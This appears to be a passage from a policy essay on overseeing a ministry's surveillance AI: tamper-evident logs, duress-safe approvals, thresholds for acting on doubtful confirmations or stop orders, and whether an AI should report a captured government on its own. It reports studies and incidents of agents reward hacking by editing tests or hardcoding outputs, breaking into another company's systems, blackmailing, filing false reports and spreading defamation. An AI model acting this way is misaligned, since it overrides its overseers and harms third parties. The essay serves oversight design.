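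Judges could also publish a national total without revealing their own numbers. For example, a judge who has issued seven orders could split the seven into 412, 903 and 692, which add up to 2,007, or seven if the thousands are ignored. The judge sends each number to a different appeal court, which can't work out the seven from that number alone. Each court adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the three sums add up to the national total, again ignoring the thousands. The full design uses twelve appeal courts and can compute more complicated statistics, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times. In the ministry's case, a committee could see that the number of searches of political groups had tripled, and ask why, without seeing any names.

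### Logging what government AI does

Forethought proposes that the US government log its use of AI comprehensively and treat those logs as federal records, which agencies may not destroy at will. It also notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data. The ministry's own log may then be the only account of what its AI did, leaving the ministry as exposed as DigiNotar was. Witnesses could show that someone had rewritten the log, but they could not restore the text because they hold only hashes. Another institution therefore has to keep a full copy, encrypted if necessary.

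Forethought proposes software that flags suspicious AI behaviour to a surveillance court or a legislative committee. If the ministry runs this software, the ministry can adjust it until nothing triggers an alert. The oversight body should therefore run it on its own copy of the log, and look for patterns such as one lawyer refusing a search and another then approving a similar one.

The volume of entries is also a problem. If the software checks 100,000 entries a month and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, a committee's staff will receive 1,000 false alarms and may start to ignore all alerts. Even Cloudflare, a large security company, could not filter its alerts well enough. Forethought also proposes giving Congress's audit office more capacity to examine AI in national security and letting whistleblowers in that field talk to Congress. A whistleblower may know what somebody left out of the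 log, which the software cannot examine.

### When a record becomes a receipt

Much of what helps an investigator also helps a coercer, who can use an inclusion proof or a signature to check that the lawyer obeyed. The cryptographers Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra described this problem for elections in 1994. Voters want proof that officials counted their votes correctly, but a receipt-free system must prevent them from using that proof to show anyone else how they voted.

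Sealing the lawyer's decision does not make it receipt-free. In Frankle and colleagues' design, whoever made a commitment can open it, so a coercer can order her to do so. To prevent this, she must be unable to open it. She could send her encrypted decision to a court server, which encrypts it again with new random numbers before logging it, so that she can't show anyone what the entry contains.

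But the lawyer also can't tell whether the server recorded her decision correctly. The server would have to give her proof that convinces her and nobody else. A code made with a secret key that she and the server share would do this. She knows that she didn't make the code, so the server must have, but a coercer knows that she could have made it herself. Kodathala and colleagues mention that an earlier version of their gateway issued receipts of this kind. They count it as a shortcoming that outsiders couldn't verify the receipts, but a lawyer under threat needs exactly that property.

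The table compares four designs for a panel of reviewers that announces its decision without the count.

| What the log contains | What a court can establish later | What a coercer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's signed decision | Who approved | Whether she obeyed |
| Sealed decisions that each reviewer can open | Who approved, if the reviewers cooperate | Whether she obeyed, if he makes her open hers |
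| Sealed decisions that only the court can open | Who approved | The panel's result, unless somebody at the court leaks more |
| The panel's result alone | That the panel approved | The panel's result |

Sealed decisions that only the court can open seem the best choice for a panel. An investigator can still find a corrupt reviewer, and a threatened reviewer can falsely claim to have obeyed. Two courts could each hold half of the decryption key, so one corrupt clerk can't open the decisions. But sealing can't protect a reviewer who decides alone, and it helps little under a unanimity rule, since an approval then shows that everybody agreed.

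The log entry for an approval that carries a duress signal must look like any other, with the same fields and the same length. But the gateway will still hold the order, and anyone who can read the log will notice an approval with no search after it. The ministry's staff, including whoever gave the order, should therefore see only sealed entries for both approvals and searches, and the court should hold the key. The coercer then learns no more from the log than from the missing location histories, which is the standard that Juels and colleagues set for elections.

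This secrecy prevents honest officials from finding out why a lawful search is stuck. It also lets somebody at the court block lawful searches by falsely claiming that a lawyer has signalled duress. The inspector general should be able to open these entries too, and should speak to the lawyer in person about every held order within a day or two.

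## What the AI does when a confirmation is missing or doubtful

While an inspector general checks on a lawyer in person, the AI still has to respond to the order. The same is true when the legal office doesn't reply or a reply fails the signature check. Most of these failures will have innocent causes, such as a broken signing device, an expired key, or the only lawyer on duty being ill. The AI can't tell from a failed check whether the cause is a flat battery or a forger, so it needs a default response that is tolerable in both cases.

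### Five possible responses

Suppose the ministry's AI has asked for confirmation of the search for the 400 protest organisers and received an unsigned "confirmed". It could act anyway, wait, refuse, ask another office, or do only the reversible part of the task.

Security engineers prefer systems that fail closed, which means they don't act when a required check is missing or fails. If a system acted anyway, the check would be worthless, because a forger would only have to make it fail.

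When the problem is a broken device, the AI holds the order and asks the office to sign again. The wait needs a deadline, because otherwise somebody could revive a forgotten order months later, when the warrant has expired. Austria's rule that an order lapses if it isn't repeated is a sensible way to end the wait.

Refusing is clearer for the official, who can then take the matter up with a person. The log should record that no valid answer arrived, not that the legal office said no. Otherwise a missing answer, caused by something as minor as a flat battery, could be treated as a refusal that only a second body can lift.

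Asking another office helps when the first is unavailable, but it also gives the official a second chance to get a confirmation. The ministry should therefore name the substitute office in advance, and the gateway should forward it any answer the first office gave.

Only a small part of this order is reversible. The AI could suspend the routine deletion of the 400 people's records, so that nothing is lost if a real approval arrives. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which an assistant asked to delete old promotional emails offers to archive them instead. But whether a step is reversible also depends on who can see the result. If the AI compiled the location histories into a draft, intending to delete it later, the official might open it first.

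For this search, the best default is probably to preserve the records, wait a day or two for a valid answer, and then let the order lapse.

### Little proof to stop, much proof to proceed

The AI may also receive a doubtful message telling it to stop. It should require far less proof for that message than for a confirmation, because obeying a false order to stop does less harm than acting on a false confirmation.

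Let H be the harm of carrying out an unlawful order, D the harm of holding up a lawful one, and p the probability that a message is genuine. To keep things simple, assume that a genuine message is right about the law and a forged one is wrong. The AI should then proceed on a confirmation only if

p × D > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + D)

and it should obey a stop order if

p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (H + D)

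If the unlawful search would do 100 times as much harm as a delay, the AI needs to be 99 per cent sure that a confirmation is genuine before acting on it, but only 1 per cent sure that a stop order is. An unsigned email from the legal office's usual address is easily enough to hold the search while somebody telephones the office, but not nearly enough to release the data.

Whether stopping or proceeding is the safer default depends on the task. If an AI pays pensions, a wrongful stop leaves people without rent money, while the state can usually recover a wrongful payment. With D at 100 and H at 1, the thresholds swap, and the AI should keep paying unless it is 99 per cent sure that the stop order is real. Similarly, an order to stop sending ambulances is in effect an order to do harm. The ministry therefore has to set the default for each kind of task before anyone is arguing about a particular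 order.

### Forged stop orders

If an AI needs little proof before it stops, an attacker could easily halt its work with a forged stop order, without stealing a key. The colonel who kept the helicopters out of Seoul's airspace delayed an unlawful mission, but a plotter who could forge that kind of refusal could also delay lawful troops on their way to protect the National Assembly. Foreign governments and criminals under investigation would have uses for forged stop orders too.

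The remedy is to let weak evidence buy only a short pause:

- An unsigned stop order holds one task for two hours, while the gateway calls back the office it claims to come from.
- A second unsigned message about the same task does not extend the pause. Otherwise twelve messages a day would block it for good.
- A stop order with the reviewing office's valid signature holds the task until that office or a court lifts it.
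- An order to halt a whole system needs signatures from two institutions and lapses after a day unless a court extends it.

An attacker could still pause every task in the ministry once. A two-hour pause would only inconvenience a tax audit, but it would be disastrous during a terrorist attack. A duty officer should therefore be able to end an unsigned pause as soon as the callback shows that nobody at the legal office sent it.

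Stopping halfway can also do damage. If an AI is moving records between databases when a stop order arrives, some records may end up in neither. OpenAI wants its models to prepare for this before they take irreversible steps, for example by saving a copy, doing a trial run, and writing down how to reverse their changes. These precautions make stopping less risky, so the AI can obey doubtful stop orders more readily.

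### When most alarms are false

A signature is either valid or not, but other checks only estimate whether a confirmation is forged. For example, software might flag a confirmation because it came at an odd hour or from a lawyer who rarely handles surveillance. Its flags will be wrong much more often than its accuracy suggests, because forgeries are rare.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 escalations, ten receive a forged answer. The software catches 95 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers.

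| | Forged answers | Honest answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |

The software raises about 109 alarms, of which only about 9 per cent (9.5 / 109.4) are real forgeries. An AI that refused every flagged order would block more than ten lawful orders for each forgery it stopped. Officials would soon ask, with good reason, for the software to be switched off.

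If the ministry investigates each alarm instead, the number of staff it needs depends on how quickly the escalations arrive. If the 10,000 escalations arrive over a month and each alarm takes two hours, there are about five alarms each working day, enough to occupy one or two people. If they arrive in a single day, the ministry needs 27 people working eight-hour shifts. A ministry that can't pay for that many people can reduce the number of escalations, use a more accurate check, or accept less thorough investigations.

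When an alarm occurs, the AI should therefore hold the order and start a second check, such as a callback. If the callback has the same error rates as the software and fails independently of it, it confirms nine of the 9.5 real alarms and only one of the 100 false ones. The AI then refuses ten orders, and nine of the refusals are right. However, about one forgery in ten now gets through, instead of one in twenty. If the same person can fool the software and answer the telephone, more forgeries get through and a smaller share of the refusals is right.

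Separating orders by kind also helps. Imagine that 100 of the 10,000 escalations concern searches of political groups, and that these include half the forgeries. An alarm would be correct 83 per cent of the time for those searches, against 5 per cent for everything else. Refusing on the first alarm would be reasonable for the search of the 400 organisers but foolish for an order of office furniture.

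### Emergencies

Some orders can't wait for a callback. If a kidnapper is driving away with a child, the location of one phone may be useless in an hour. If the rule required a callback every time, someone would eventually die because of the delay, and the public would then want the whole system abolished.

Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can authorise surveillance in an emergency before a court approves it, but must inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally can't use what it collected. Many hospitals have a similar arrangement, known as break-glass access, under which a doctor can open a restricted patient file in an emergency but must justify it afterwards.

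In the ministry, it could work as follows:

1. The official signs a statement that names the person in danger and the data needed to help them.
2. The gateway tries the duty lawyer for ten minutes.
3. If nobody answers, the database releases only that data, such as one telephone's position for the next 24 hours.
4. The gateway notifies the court at once, and a judge examines the case the next morning.
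5. If there was no emergency, the ministry deletes the data and informs the person it tracked, and the official answers for the false statement.

The limit on the data is the main safeguard. Later review can lead to punishment for a false claim, but it can't make the official forget what the data showed, and an official who expects to be in power next week may not fear the judge. The search for the 400 organisers would not qualify for this route, because nobody's life depends on where those people were last week.

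Forgers like to claim an emergency because haste removes the checks that would expose them. If, to use invented rates, six forgers in ten claim that lives are at stake, compared with one honest official in twenty, the claim multiplies the odds of forgery by 12. But the 10,000 escalations would still include only six urgent forgeries and about 500 urgent honest requests, so an urgent request would be genuine nearly 99 per cent of the time. At these or similar rates, urgency is a good reason to make a quick call, but not to refuse the request.

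An emergency exception also has to be in the rules beforehand, because if the AI can be argued into making one, a convincing liar can get one. OpenAI tells its models not to let a lower-ranking message change how they read a higher-ranking rule, and one of its examples is the argument that thousands of people will die if the model doesn't comply.

### What developers tell their models

Three rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are directly relevant to doubtful confirmations. If the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should err on the side of asking the user before taking any potentially costly action. If two of the highest-level rules conflict, it should default to inaction. It must also stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, which limits what it may do, even when going outside that scope seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, and when the timer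 runs out, the model stops until somebody confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates to must respect the same limits and obey requests to stop.

These defaults are sensible for the ministry as long as its own instructions send doubts to the legal office rather than back to the official who wants the search.

OpenAI also forbids its models from enforcing law or morality on their own initiative, and lists whistleblowing as an example. This is from the October 2025 version of the rules, which OpenAI has since revised, so the current wording may differ.

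Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the company's own models, takes a similar position. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that models must not resist shutdown by authorised people or expand their goals on their own. Microsoft published the draft on 14 September 2026 for six weeks of consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

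A model that must accept shutdown from authorised people needs some way to recognise them, but a strict check would let it ignore a real order to stop. If the evidence is weak, the model can pause briefly without having to decide whether the order is real.

The rule about failing matters because an AI that treats an unanswered question as an obstacle may look for a way past it. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, recounts an incident in which OpenAI's agents faced test tasks that were impossible as configured. They looked for workarounds instead of reporting the fault, and ended up breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its own analysis, OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes.

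### Whether a channel changes what models do

If agents misbehave partly because they see no acceptable way to stop, giving them one should help. Gomez tested this in 2025 with a blackmail scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which used artificial situations to find out whether a model would turn against its own organisation. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time of publication. Across ten models, adding an escalation channel cut the rate of harmful actions from 38.73 per cent to 1.21 per cent. Because the scenario was designed to provoke bad behaviour, the fall is more informative than either rate.

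In Gomez's 2026 study, eight models each worked on nine programming problems whose automatic tests were faulty, for example because they rejected correct answers. A model could cheat by writing the expected outputs into its program or by editing the tests. In some runs, the model also received a tool for reporting problems to a human, a written policy against cheating, or both. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

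| What the models received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A short instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and Gomez found no measurable drop in how many problems they solved. The two that still cheated were both Google Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated slightly more often with the tool alone than with neither.

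The tool had less effect than the policy, so a ministry that installs an escalation channel without a clear duty to use it may be disappointed. Models often detected a fault without reporting it. Their visible reasoning or code comments raised a concern about the tests in 44 per cent of all runs, but their submitted answers did so in only 12 per cent. When models did use the tool, they correctly identified the fault in 153 of 154 reports. Gomez also cites work by Luo and colleagues on tasks that can't be completed, in which most of 13 models stopped in fewer than half the cases where they should have.

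The study used only nine problems, all from one collection, and Gomez left out six models that rarely cheated to begin with. The tool's instructions said that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the study can't separate the effect of having a channel from the effect of being told to use it. No one answered the reports; the tool returned a fixed receipt saying that a human would look at the matter, and the model could then finish. The results are good evidence that models will ask when asking is easy and expected, but they don't show whether a model under pressure to finish would wait two days for a signature or notice that a reply was forged.

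### When every channel is captured

The hardest case is when the person who wants the search controls the legal office, the inspector general and the court. Every answer the AI can get is then worthless as confirmation. The AI can refuse to help, and people disagree about whether it should also tell somebody outside the government.

The first argument for refusing and doing nothing more is that the AI sees only messages and files, and anyone who controls those can make an honest ministry look captured. An attacker who wants the ministry's secrets could plant evidence of a conspiracy and give the AI the address of a journalist to contact. In *Agents of Chaos*, an impostor's story was enough to make an agent spread a defamatory accusation. Gomez cites experiments by Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of their competitors. Many copies of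 one model may also make the same mistake on the same day.

Reporting also cannot be undone, so under the arithmetic for stopping and proceeding, an AI needs strong proof to report but little to refuse. If it reported every alarm in the example of the 10,000 escalations, it would make about 100 false accusations and expose nine or ten forgeries.

OpenAI's further reason is that it wants models to follow a chain of command instead of pursuing humanity's benefit on their own, because otherwise the company that trained them would be deciding moral questions for everyone. In practice, developers who tolerated outside reports would also find it harder to spot a model that had simply stopped taking instructions. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic distinguishes a model that goes along with a harmful request from one that understands its conflict with the operator and pursues its own goal through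 an unauthorised channel. A principled whistleblower looks a lot like the second from the outside.

The case for reporting starts with the fact that refusing achieves little. Comey and Mueller could resign in protest in 2004, but the ministry can replace an AI that refuses, and no one outside need ever know. Secrecy is the main protection for a leader who has captured every internal check, and a silent refusal preserves it. The 400 organisers would never learn that they had a reason to go to court, to a newspaper, or across the border.

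Supporters can also answer the point about uncertainty by noting that many countries protect human whistleblowers who turn out to be wrong, if they had reasonable grounds and went to a proper recipient. An AI's report could simply state that it received an order of a certain kind, asked for confirmation, and got none that it could verify. It needn't accuse anyone or include the secret files. A legislator or foreign court could then ask questions, and a false alarm would cause only brief embarrassment.

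The disagreement depends on how reliably an AI can tell that every channel is captured, and on how much a refusal achieves if nobody hears of it. AIs are poor at detecting such capture today. An impostor would also claim that the legal office has fallen into the wrong hands, and the AI has no trusted office left to ask. How much a refusal achieves depends on the ministry's design. If the database itself rejects unapproved searches, the official gains nothing by replacing the AI, so refusing achieves much more.

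Part of the dispute disappears if the AI doesn't decide whether to report. OpenAI's models aren't allowed to report anyone, but the company monitors their use and may, after human review, refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. A legislature could similarly require the gateway to report every unanswered or refused escalation to several named bodies, including at least one that the government can't appoint. The gateway would send these notices whatever the AI believed about anyone's motives, so a forger could not persuade the AI to send one to a stranger. Gomez points out that reports from AI agents need authentication too. The gateway would have to sign each notice, or the minister's opponents could forge them.

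If those bodies have also been compromised, the better rule for present systems is to refuse, keep the record, and answer truthfully if someone with a right to know asks. Under this rule, an AI will sometimes stay silent about a real crime. An AI that reported on its own judgement would avoid some of those silences, but it would also give anyone who can fake a conspiracy a way to get secrets out of a lawful government.
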